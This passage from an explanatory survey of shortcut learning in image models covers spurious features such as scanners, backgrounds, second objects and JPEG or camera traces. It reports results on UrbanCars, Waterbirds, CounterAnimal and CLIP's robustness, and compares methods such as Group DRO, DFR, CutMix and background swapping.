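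A radiology resident interviewed by Sourget and colleagues named the scanner as the main source of diversity in X-rays. The scanner was also the source of a shortcut, because the Philips scanner supplied 270 of the 306 training images with pneumothorax, though the two scanners took about the same number of images overall. Networks trained on images from both scanners gave unusually low probabilities to the three test images with pneumothorax from the other scanner. Networks trained only on Philips images classified these three better.

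Three images are very little evidence, but the overall scores support the same conclusion. The networks trained on the full collection had an AUC of 0.796 on the whole test set, but only 0.636 among Philips images and 0.525 among images from the other scanner. A model can score higher overall than within either group if it generally gives one group higher probabilities. Here, 74 of the 77 test images with pneumothorax came from the Philips scanner, so a rule based only on the scanner would have an AUC of about 0.73. That is higher than the 0.652 of the networks trained on Philips images alone, which could not learn a link between scanner and pneumothorax.

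## Does breaking one spurious correlation strengthen another?

Breaking one spurious correlation can make a model rely more on another, even when the second is no stronger in the data than before. The robot experiments in the previous section removed a single spurious feature, the camera angle. Photographs usually contain several, and a network that can no longer use the easiest may learn the next easiest instead of the core feature.

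### An example with three features

We can show this by adding size as an input to the linear model that explained simplicity bias. Suppose every training square is red and large, and every training circle is blue and small. Let the strengths of colour, size and shape in the input be 3, 2 and 1. As before, their contributions add up to the label when training stops. The contributions are proportional to the squared strengths, 9 : 4 : 1, so colour supplies 0.64 of the output, size 0.29 and shape 0.07.

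Now suppose someone repaints half of the squares and half of the circles, so that colour no longer predicts shape. Size still matches shape in every image. The next table shows the results of training on these images. In the last three columns, a positive output is correct.

| Training data | Colour | Size | Shape | Output if only colour misleads | Output if only size misleads | Output if both mislead |
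|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match shape | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.29 | 0.43 | −0.86 |
| Colour link broken | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Both links broken | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the repainting, the model correctly classifies images with a misleading colour but fails on images with a misleading size, which it used to get right. The contributions of size and shape have both grown 2.8-fold, because breaking the colour link leaves more of the label for all the remaining features to explain. Size's contribution has grown more in absolute terms only because it was larger to begin with.

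Which cue takes over also depends on how well each one predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network with two shortcuts, one 95% predictive and the other 78%. The paper's measure of availability was higher for the 78% shortcut, but the 95% shortcut had more influence on the test predictions.

### UrbanCars

The claim that fixing one shortcut worsens another comes from Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built an image dataset, UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The images have two spurious features, the background and a second object to the right of the car. The background is either urban, such as an alley, or country, such as a forest road. Urban objects include fire plugs and stop signs, and country objects include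 cows and horses.

In training, the background matches the car in 95% of images, and so does the object, independently of the background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which also uses the data set, puts the training set at 8,000 images. That gives these groups:

| Background | Second object | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Mismatched | Matches | 4.75% | 380 |
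| Matches | Mismatched | 4.75% | 380 |
| Mismatched | Mismatched | 0.25% | 20 |

Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images where the background and the object are both misleading, so it cannot show which one a model depends on. Li and colleagues therefore measure three drops from in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. The background gap is the drop on images where only the background is mismatched, the object gap is the drop where only the object is mismatched, and the combined gap is the drop where both are.

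With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.6% in distribution. It lost 15.3 points when the background was mismatched, 11.2 when the object was mismatched, and 69.2 when both were, which is far more than the first two losses combined. The three-feature example suggests that this happens because one correct cue can compensate for a mismatched one.

### Which methods moved the problem

Li and colleagues then tested methods meant to make networks more robust. One of them, Group DRO, was introduced in the same paper as Waterbirds. During training it gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error, so it needs a label for the spurious feature in every image. CutMix, which needs no such label, pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their class labels in proportion. The table shows some of the results, with each gap given as the number of points lost.

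| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
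| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR, both labels | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When only one feature had labels, Group DRO nearly closed the gap for that feature but more than doubled the gap for the other. Three other methods that use such labels, including DFR, showed the same pattern, though DFR's increases were much smaller. When both features had labels, all four methods reduced both gaps.

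Just Train Twice relies on the errors of its first network, which depend on when that network's training stops. After one pass through the data, the network's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one pass therefore picks out the images with a mismatched background, and stopping after two picks out more of those with a mismatched object. Each version reduced the accuracy gap for one of these cues and increased it for the other.

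The effect was not universal. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, slightly reduced both gaps.

The proposed remedy, the *Last Layer Ensemble*, requires the number and type of shortcuts, but not their value in each image. For each known shortcut, it creates altered training images, such as cars with swapped backgrounds. It then trains a separate final classifier on each type of alteration and one on the original images, all using the same representation. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles, and this estimate determines how the predictions are weighted. This left gaps of only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The comparison gives the method an advantage, because it used alterations aimed at both planted features, while most of its competitors had no information about either.

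Li and colleagues also found a natural case in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters and networks use it to recognize cartons. Retraining the final classifier with altered textures reduced the accuracy loss on restyled images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But adding a watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before retraining. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Most of the other increases on ImageNet were below 10% of the original gap, so UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence.

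### Does the model really rely more on the other cue?

The object gap can grow even if a network relies no more on the object than before. The gap is measured on images where the background still matches the car, which helps an ordinary network. A method that stops the network from using the background removes that help. In the three-feature example, deleting colour's contribution and leaving the other two unchanged gives 0.07 − 0.29, which is enough to make the answer wrong. The loss of accuracy on these images is real either way, but part of it may come from losing the background's help rather than from relying more on the object.

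In every test where a method had labels for only one feature, accuracy on the doubly mismatched images was higher than with ordinary training. Group DRO with background labels, for example, reached about 40% on these images, against 29% with ordinary training. These partial fixes increased errors in the groups where only the unlabelled cue misleads, but reduced them in the group that was worst off.

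A more direct measure is to swap the background or the object in an image and count how often the answer changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports this alongside the gaps, from three runs of each method on UrbanCars:

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Answers changed by background swap | Answers changed by object swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
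| EIIL | 7.2 | 10.1 | 55.9 | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| Sebra | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 | – | – |
| ShortcutProbe | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Peel, with a list of cues | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

None of the methods with swap results became more sensitive to either cue than ordinary training. EIIL, which infers groups from a briefly trained network, raised the object gap to 24.7 points in one version of the 2023 tests but left it unchanged in the retest. Sebra fits the original claim best because it reduced the background gap and had a larger object gap, but its object gap has a standard deviation of 8 points and it has no swap results. Ordinary training still fails badly when both cues mislead, but the retest shows that a method can reduce one shortcut without increasing the other.

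Results on medical images are similar. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained a small "teacher" network on images without the shortcut. They trained a "student" on the biased data while pushing its predictions, including those read from its intermediate layers, towards the teacher's. In one test the data contained two artificial cues, one correlated with disease and the other with its absence. In most cases the student did about as well as a network trained on images without any cues. The teacher's data contained neither cue, so this method also deals with all the known shortcuts at once.

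### What each method has to know in advance

Reweighting and augmentation both change the distribution that the model in effect trains on. If group g makes up a share p(g) of the data and receives weight w(g), training proceeds as if its share were

p′(g) = w(g) p(g) / Σ w(h) p(h), with the sum over all groups h.

On UrbanCars, a developer with background labels can weight the images so that the two kinds of background are equally common for each type of car. This removes the link between background and car but leaves the link between object and car at full strength, because the object matches the car in 95% of images whether the background matches (7,220 of 7,600) or not (380 of 400). Balancing both features requires labels for both. It also requires giving each of the 20 images where neither matches the car 361 times the weight of an image where both do, and a large network can memorise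 those 20 images.

DFR changes the distribution only for the final classifier, so it needs labels for a smaller, balanced set of images. It also needs a representation that already contains the core feature. Unlike these two methods, augmentation can fill empty cells, but only if someone knows which part of an image to change.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate this for backgrounds. For Waterbirds, they marked the bird patches in 287 images and trained a detector on them. The detector separates bird from background in the whole training set, and an image generator fills in the area where the bird was. During training, each bird appears on a background from an image of a randomly chosen class. This requires no background labels, because the class predicts the background well in data where the two are correlated.

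They tested the method on Waterbirds with and without the minority groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | With minority groups | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Heavy general augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier swapping method, exact outlines of all birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated background swapping | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

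The second column illustrates the argument about empty cells. Without birds on mismatched backgrounds, Group DRO and DFR did worse than ordinary training, whereas swapping lost almost no accuracy. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little, and filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The outlines mattered more, and accuracy dropped sharply when the detector's training labels marked only patches entirely inside the bird.

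Swapping was less complete on Spawrious, a benchmark by Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) with generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In the training data for its "many-to-many" tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, and the test exchanges these pairs. A background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds but doesn't identify which one, like the partial shortcuts in the experiments on combination coverage. On the hardest of these tasks, Roder and Schweighofer report worst-group accuracy of 64.3% for their method, 51.3% for ordinary training and 47.1% for Group DRO.

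A swap changes everything outside the object, so the method could break several background cues at once. On UrbanCars, it might remove the second object along with the scene. It would leave cues on the object itself, such as a car's colour, and Roder and Schweighofer did not test whether models came to rely more on those cues.

General augmentation requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but its effect depends on what the shortcut looks like. On UrbanCars, CutMix more than halved the object gap but tripled the background gap. Boland and colleagues found similarly mixed results in chest X-rays where an artificial cue was 95% correlated with a collapsed lung. They measured the difference in detection rates between patients whose cue fits the correlation and patients whose cue contradicts it. When the cue was a small square in a fixed place, CutMix lowered this difference from 0.91 to 0.33. When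 the cue was faint noise over the whole image, the difference was 0.94 under ordinary training and 0.98 with CutMix. A pasted patch can cover a small cue or separate it from the rest of its image, but a patch of background or noise still contains the cue, and CutMix gives the new image a share of the label from the patch's original image.

When the cue is known, examples that contradict it help more than ordinary extra data. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) studies a network that had learned to associate a small patch with cars. In all five runs, correcting the network with a mix of cars without the patch and other objects with it worked better than using the same number of comparable images that all lacked the patch.

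### How weak can a correlation be?

If networks ignored weak correlations, a developer would only need to deal with the few strong ones. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks ignore them, using coloured squares at the edge of each image. They varied how often the colour matched the class from 52% to 80%, where 50% would mean no correlation. They trained networks ten times per setting on nine two-way ImageNet classification tasks and on detecting melanoma in photographs of skin.

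As the correlation rose, performance improved steadily on test images that kept the same pairing of colour and class, and fell on images that changed it. There was no level below which the networks ignored the colour, and the effect was already visible when colour matched class between 52% and 60% of the time. A 60% match gives only 0.03 bits of information about the class, compared with 0.71 bits at 95%. The same pattern appeared with real artefacts in skin images, such as rulers, hair and ink markings.

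Even an ideal classifier would give some weight to a weak cue, because the evidence about a skin lesion is often incomplete. Bissoto and colleagues did not compare their networks with such a classifier, so their results show that weak correlations affect predictions, but not that networks rely on them too much.

One worry is that many weak cues add up. A majority vote among 25 independent cues, each right 60% of the time, would be right 84.6% of the time. Breaking two of the cues would lower that only to 83.6%. A developer who breaks shortcuts one by one would therefore see almost no change in accuracy each time, even if no remaining cue became stronger.

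Boland and colleagues also found that a small number of contaminated images in the teacher's data can worsen the student's results. They added the artificial cue to 5%, 10% or 15% of the sick patients in the teacher's data and to none of the healthy ones. The correlation in the student's data was always 85%. When the cue was noise or a fixed square, the student's results were noticeably worse from 5% onwards. When it was a square in a random place, they stayed close to those of a network trained without cues, even at 15%. The experiment tests how clean a teacher's data must be, since the student always had a strong shortcut available. The cue was rare in the teacher's data, but every image that contained it showed a sick patient. At 5%, it supplies about as much information as a colour that matches the label 60% of the time.

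Other systems do seem to have a threshold. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on prompts containing a superficial cue that was correlated with the use of a search tool. On mathematics problems, the cue led to many needless searches when at least 80% of the training examples fitted the correlation, and to few at 70% or below. The paper leaves open whether this threshold holds for other cues. The two results may differ partly because of what was measured, since a small change in a classifier's scores can alter how it ranks patients, while an agent either searches or doesn't.

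### Networks often learn the core feature too

A network that relies on a shortcut can still learn other features. When Bissoto and colleagues removed the squares from the test images, or gave them colours not seen in training, performance hardly depended on how biased the training data had been. The slope of performance against training bias was 0.13 without squares and 0.14 with new colours, compared with about 1.2 with the familiar colours. The networks had learned to recognise the objects and lesions, but they relied partly on the familiar colours instead when those were present.

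Their correlations stopped at 80%. Boland and colleagues used correlations of up to 100%, where nothing in the data contradicts the shortcut. The next table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for detecting a collapsed lung after ordinary training. A network trained without cues scored 0.754 on the clean images.

| Cue in training | Test images with the cue equally common in both classes | Clean test images |
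|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.489 | 0.491 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.599 |
| Square in a random place | 0.554 | 0.704 |

When the shortcut was a randomly placed square, the network had learned most of what it needed to diagnose the disease but still used the square. It had learned nothing useful about the disease when the shortcut was noise. How much a network learns about the core feature therefore depends on how easy the shortcut is to extract.

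If the representation still contains the core feature, a developer may be able to reduce reliance on the shortcut without collecting new images, as DFR does on Waterbirds. But on UrbanCars, DFR still lost 45.2 points when both cues were misleading, even with labels for both. The representation may have contained too little information about the cars, or the rarest groups may have been too small to retrain on.

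Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tries to make networks extract more features. The thesis reports that this overcame spurious correlations in simple settings, without special assumptions about the task, training objective or architecture. In language modelling, however, groups of networks trained to differ from one another did no better out of distribution than groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

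Learning more features doesn't determine which ones a model should rely on when the training data has no examples in which those features predict different labels, but a little more information can be enough. In Boland and colleagues' skin-lesion experiments, the cue and diagnosis were perfectly correlated in the student model's data, and a teacher model trained on only 56 images without the cue substantially reduced the student's bias.

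## Do image models trained on web-scale data still take shortcuts?

Image models trained on web-scale data still take shortcuts. They depend less on some of the cues that mislead ImageNet models, but web data has its own correlations, between animals and habitats and between subjects and cameras. Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and later models trained the same way.

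CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. One network turns each image into a list of numbers and a second network does the same for each text. Training makes the two lists similar for true pairs and dissimilar for false ones. For a batch of N pairs with image vectors x and text vectors y, half of the training loss, as Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, is

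−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ],

where τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image i out of all N texts. The other half of the loss picks the right image for each text.

To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This *zero-shot* method needs no labelled training images. The training loss doesn't require the model to distinguish an animal from its surroundings. If texts about polar bears usually come with snowy pictures, the model can use the snow to match text to picture. CLIP also locates objects poorly. When Ranasinghe and colleagues had it mark out objects in photographs, its regions overlapped the true ones by only 16.4% on average, compared with 50.8% for their modified version.

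### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

On ImageNetV2, the near-copy of ImageNet's test set mentioned earlier, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP loses about 6. More accurate models generally do better on both test sets, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Researchers fit a curve β that predicts an ImageNet model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model f is how far it lies above the curve:

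ρ(f) = accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

If ImageNet models with 75% accuracy typically fall to 63%, a CLIP model that falls from 75% to 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's advantage.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
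|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Random subsets of one training set (earlier studies) | None |
| Text during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier trained on the same ImageNet images | None on most shifts |
| Wording of the test captions | Over 100 variations | No more than mixing in random answers |
| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Source of the images | Photographs from Flickr instead of ImageNet | Clear increase |

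In the experiment in the second row, models trained on the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images were no more robust than models trained on the class labels.

The last row is based on YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. Fang and colleagues also trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier with labels from captions that contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored almost as high, at 35.7% and 18.8%, and had similar effective robustness. Text therefore helps mainly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them.

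Fang and colleagues credit the "more diverse" training distribution. Their experiments change the whole dataset at once, so they show that the source of the images matters but not which of its properties is responsible. The test sets also include sketches, paintings and other renditions, which are rare in ImageNet, so this change is closer to diversity shift than to a broken link between object and background.

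Near-duplicates of test images in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's generalization. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed images from a 200-million-image training set until it was no closer to the test sets than ImageNet's own training data. The largest relative drop in accuracy was 11.1%, on sketches.

### Bird feeders, flags and graffiti

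A more direct test for shortcuts is to show a model the spurious feature without the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched an ImageNet classifier for such features and confirmed 322 of them by hand, in 233 of the 1,000 classes. For example, about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training photographs show a bird feeder and another 15% show part of one, and classifiers label feeders with no bird present "hummingbird". They also label graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus "koala".

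Neuhaus and colleagues took 100 of these features and, for each one, collected 75 real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. They then used AUC (where 1 is perfect) to measure how well a model's score for the class separates these photographs from true examples.

| Model | ImageNet only (1,000 classes) | First ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | First LAION-2B, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
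| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.879 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | – | – | 0.912 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | – | – |

ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection, with about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. LAION-2B has about two billion captioned web images. Pretraining on either dataset helped ConvNeXt-L, but LAION-2B helped less, even though it is far larger and the model pretrained on it also used a higher image resolution. Neuhaus and colleagues also found no improvement over pretraining on ImageNet-21k in the other web-scale models they tested.

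The labels probably explain this. Flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, so training penalizes a model for labeling a feeder as a hummingbird. Web captions often don't mention such things. Some shortcuts still survived training on ImageNet-21k, and the flagpole and bookshop classes remained strongly affected.

How developers adapt a web-trained model also affects its reliance on shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compared 89 models, found that training a new final classifier on ImageNet significantly reduced CLIP's effective robustness, even though the image representation stayed fixed. The classifier can learn ImageNet's correlations from a representation that contains both the object and what usually appears with it. Different models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between any two models'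 gaps. This suggests the gaps come largely from the data.

*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP used directly is more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual features, and that larger versions do better. CLIP did much worse than the classifiers on problems introduced by captions. For example, it confused the two meanings of "crane" and mistook words written in an image for the things they name.

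Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph in their test only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers misclassified it. A model trained on different data may pass the test because it has learned other shortcuts, which these photographs would not contain.

### Animals in unusual places

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used CLIP's own errors to build a benchmark called CounterAnimal. They took photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, sorted those of each animal by background, and measured one small CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on each background. They kept 45 animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 points. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the "easy" set (7,174 in all), and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the "hard"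 set (5,926).

That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Across all animals, it fell from 67.1% on each animal's best background to 37.0% on its worst, a gap of 30 points. This gap exaggerates the effect, because the backgrounds were chosen using that model's own results, which partly reflect chance errors. Other models give a fairer estimate. Every CLIP model among them had a gap, from 9 to 24 points.

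The next table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet models of similar accuracy on the easy photographs.

| CLIP model and training data | Easy | Gap | ImageNet model | Easy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 20.0 | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 17.3 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 16.0 | ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 13.6 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 85.7% | 12.6 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 10.6 | ConvNeXt-S | 88.3% | 8.3 |
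| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 9.4 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 7.7 |

The first four CLIP models trained on the same data and differ in size, and the largest has about half the gap of the smallest. More data made less difference. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which is five times larger, reduced the gap from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 points for ViT-L/14. Even these small reductions may overstate the benefit of LAION-2B, because the model used to select the photographs had trained on LAION-400M. Wang and colleagues left LAION-400M out of their comparison of dataset sizes for that reason.

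Filtering helped more. ViT-L/14 had a gap of 9.4 points instead of 16.0 when trained on DataComp-1B, which is more strictly filtered than LAION-2B and has about half as many images. These results fit the earlier finding that adding images of familiar combinations does little, and Uselis and colleagues' finding that many noun-adjective pairs are missing from LAION-400M's captions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP, but in the pairs above, CLIP's gap is only about 2 to 3 points larger. The difference varies more with OpenAI's original models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has a gap about 5 points larger than the ImageNet ViT-B/16's, but OpenAI's ViT-B/16 does slightly better than VGG-11. The backgrounds also affect the ImageNet models, which lose between 8 and 20 points.

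Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training on captions should not prevent shortcuts. They consider linear networks and one core and one spurious feature. The core feature has strength 1 and spread σ, and the spurious one has strength μ and spread s and agrees with the label in a share p of the training pairs. For large datasets and p close to 1, the zero-shot error on images where the two features disagree is at least 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

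κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²].

With σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 1, κ = −1/2.5 = −0.4, so the model misclassifies at least 65.5% of the mismatched images. The corresponding formula for matched images gives an accuracy of 97.7%. As in the linear model of simplicity bias, a strong enough spurious feature outweighs the core one.

Unlike the theorem, an experiment by Wang and colleagues compares CLIP with an ordinary classifier. They fine-tuned CLIP on images whose background colour matched the class 80% of the time. Using CLIP's loss made the model no more robust than ordinary training did, even when the captions named the colour. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that text and the contrastive loss don't provide robustness by themselves. The two groups still reached different conclusions about CLIP because they tested different distribution shifts.

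### How much of the gap comes from the background?

CounterAnimal compares different photographs rather than the same animal on two backgrounds, so differences besides the background can contribute to the gap. For example, a vulture photographed against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by branches.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the background to test whether it caused the whole gap. They used a segmentation model to outline everything in a photograph, placed each object on plain grey, enlarged it to fill the frame and passed it to OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. The gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, which suggests that the background did not cause all of it.

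The 8.5 figure comes from a version that decides which outline is the animal by using the correct label, which a real application wouldn't have. A second version chooses the outline for which the predictions of several CLIP models are least uncertain. The table compares both versions with the original images on CounterAnimal and four other tests.

| Test | Original image | Object chosen with the label | Object chosen without it |
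|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, gap | 15.0 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet-D, altered backgrounds | 17.6% | 68.0% | 60.4% |

The choice of outline hardly affects the CounterAnimal result. On the other tests it matters more, and on ImageNet-9 the label-free version does worse than the original image. (The Waterbirds baseline is also far above the 35% to 53% quoted earlier for other versions of CLIP, so zero-shot scores on that dataset depend heavily on the model and set-up.)

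In a second experiment, AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also takes the outline as input, reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against the background as the cause of the gap, because AlphaCLIP's input still includes the background.

Judging by the grey-background figures, the surroundings account for somewhat less than half of the gap, and the hard photographs seem to be harder for other reasons too. This share is approximate, because enlarging each animal also removes differences in size, which would make the estimate too high, and any scenery left in by imperfect outlines would make it too low.

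So the evidence still supports the claim that CLIP uses the background, but CounterAnimal overstates how much. The objection is more serious for the comparisons between models. CLIP's disadvantage of a few points against ImageNet models is smaller than the part of the gap that remains without any background, and Rubinstein and colleagues did not repeat the masking with ImageNet models. Larger CLIP models may have smaller gaps because they are better at recognising awkward poses and partly hidden animals. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but that measure adjusts for accuracy on the easy photographs and cannot correct for a difference in difficulty between the two groups.

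Despite this objection, *SwordBench* (2026) cites the drop on CounterAnimal as a sign that CLIP relies partly on context. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* builds a stricter test from the same photographs. In training, each of two similar animals appears on only one background, and the test swaps the backgrounds. Here too, failure could come from harder photographs as well as from reliance on the background.

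Other evidence points more clearly to the background. In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell spiders from crabs. It correctly classified only about 42% of spiders on beaches, which is worse than chance, and 90% after they removed the beach. Almost the whole deficit disappeared, unlike on CounterAnimal, but spiders on beaches were the worst group in a task designed around a misleading background. The background also affected CLIP and SigLIP in Sahoo and colleagues' 2026 tests on paired Waterbirds images, which show the same bird against different backgrounds.

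Models that answer questions about images often use a CLIP encoder, so they may inherit its shortcuts. In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues gave two such models 20 easily confused labels per animal. MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% on the easy photographs and 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA 1.5 scored 40.1% and 30.1%. These gaps look small partly because the models' accuracy was lower to begin with. On the ImageNet-D backgrounds, Rubinstein and colleagues list 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5 in 2025. Both models are several generations behind the multimodal systems of 2026, so these scores are poor evidence about current systems.

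### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts in web data are invisible to people. Cameras and image software leave faint patterns in the pixels, for example from lens settings or JPEG compression. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) found that these traces affect which images a model represents as similar. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) investigated the cause.

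They argue that the traces become shortcuts because people photograph different subjects in different ways. In about 40 million LAION images with camera records, pictures captioned as football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so focal length helps to predict the caption.

A linear classifier trained on the fixed representations of models trained on ImageNet can predict camera and compression settings well above chance, so the representations contain traces of these settings.

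The second question is whether the traces change a model's answers. Stojnić and colleagues label each test image according to the most similar labelled images. In one version, only the images of the correct class have the same JPEG settings as the test image, and in the other, only the images of the wrong classes do. A model that ignores compression would score the same in both. To test the effect of cameras, they take a query photograph and search for one of the same content taken with another type of camera. The distractors come either from the same type of camera as the query or from a different type.

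The effects on ordinary models are modest. The accuracy of a model trained on generated images of ImageNet's classes differed by 2.0 points between the two JPEG versions and by 6.1 points in the same test with resizing. Stojnić and colleagues describe this as comparable to training on the real ImageNet. The test lines up every image's settings with or against the right answer, so everyday collections would usually produce smaller effects. All the generated images had the same compression, so the result also suggests that image generators reproduce such traces.

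Stojnić and colleagues tested whether a correlation between JPEG settings and class causes a model to rely on compression traces. They recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of settings, giving each class its own combination in a chosen share of images. As that share rose, a ResNet-50 relied more on the traces. Its accuracy eventually fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training set. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the traces were easiest to detect in the middle layers and faded in later ones, but when the correlation was strong, they kept getting clearer towards the output.

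A repeat of the camera test used three LAION subsets of 6.4 million images each. Training on the subset with the strongest link between camera settings and topics made a CLIP-style model more sensitive to the camera and worse at recognising content. The subset with the weakest link gave the best recognition. Because the subsets were the same size, this is good evidence that the correlation itself causes the problem.

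Among released models, CLIP, SigLIP and some ImageNet classifiers are the most sensitive. DINOv2 is among the least, probably because it learns without labels or captions and its training randomly blurs images, shifts their colours and turns them grey. Models trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive than models trained on the smaller ImageNet, whose classes are less strongly linked to compression. ImageNet-21k therefore strengthened this shortcut, although it weakened the bird-feeder one.

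Reducing one trace tended to reduce the others. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to existing models and trained it to hide JPEG settings, which also made the models less sensitive to resizing and the camera. They contrast this with the UrbanCars results, where removing one shortcut could worsen another. The results likely differ because camera and compression traces share the same fine pixel patterns, whereas a background and a second object have little in common.

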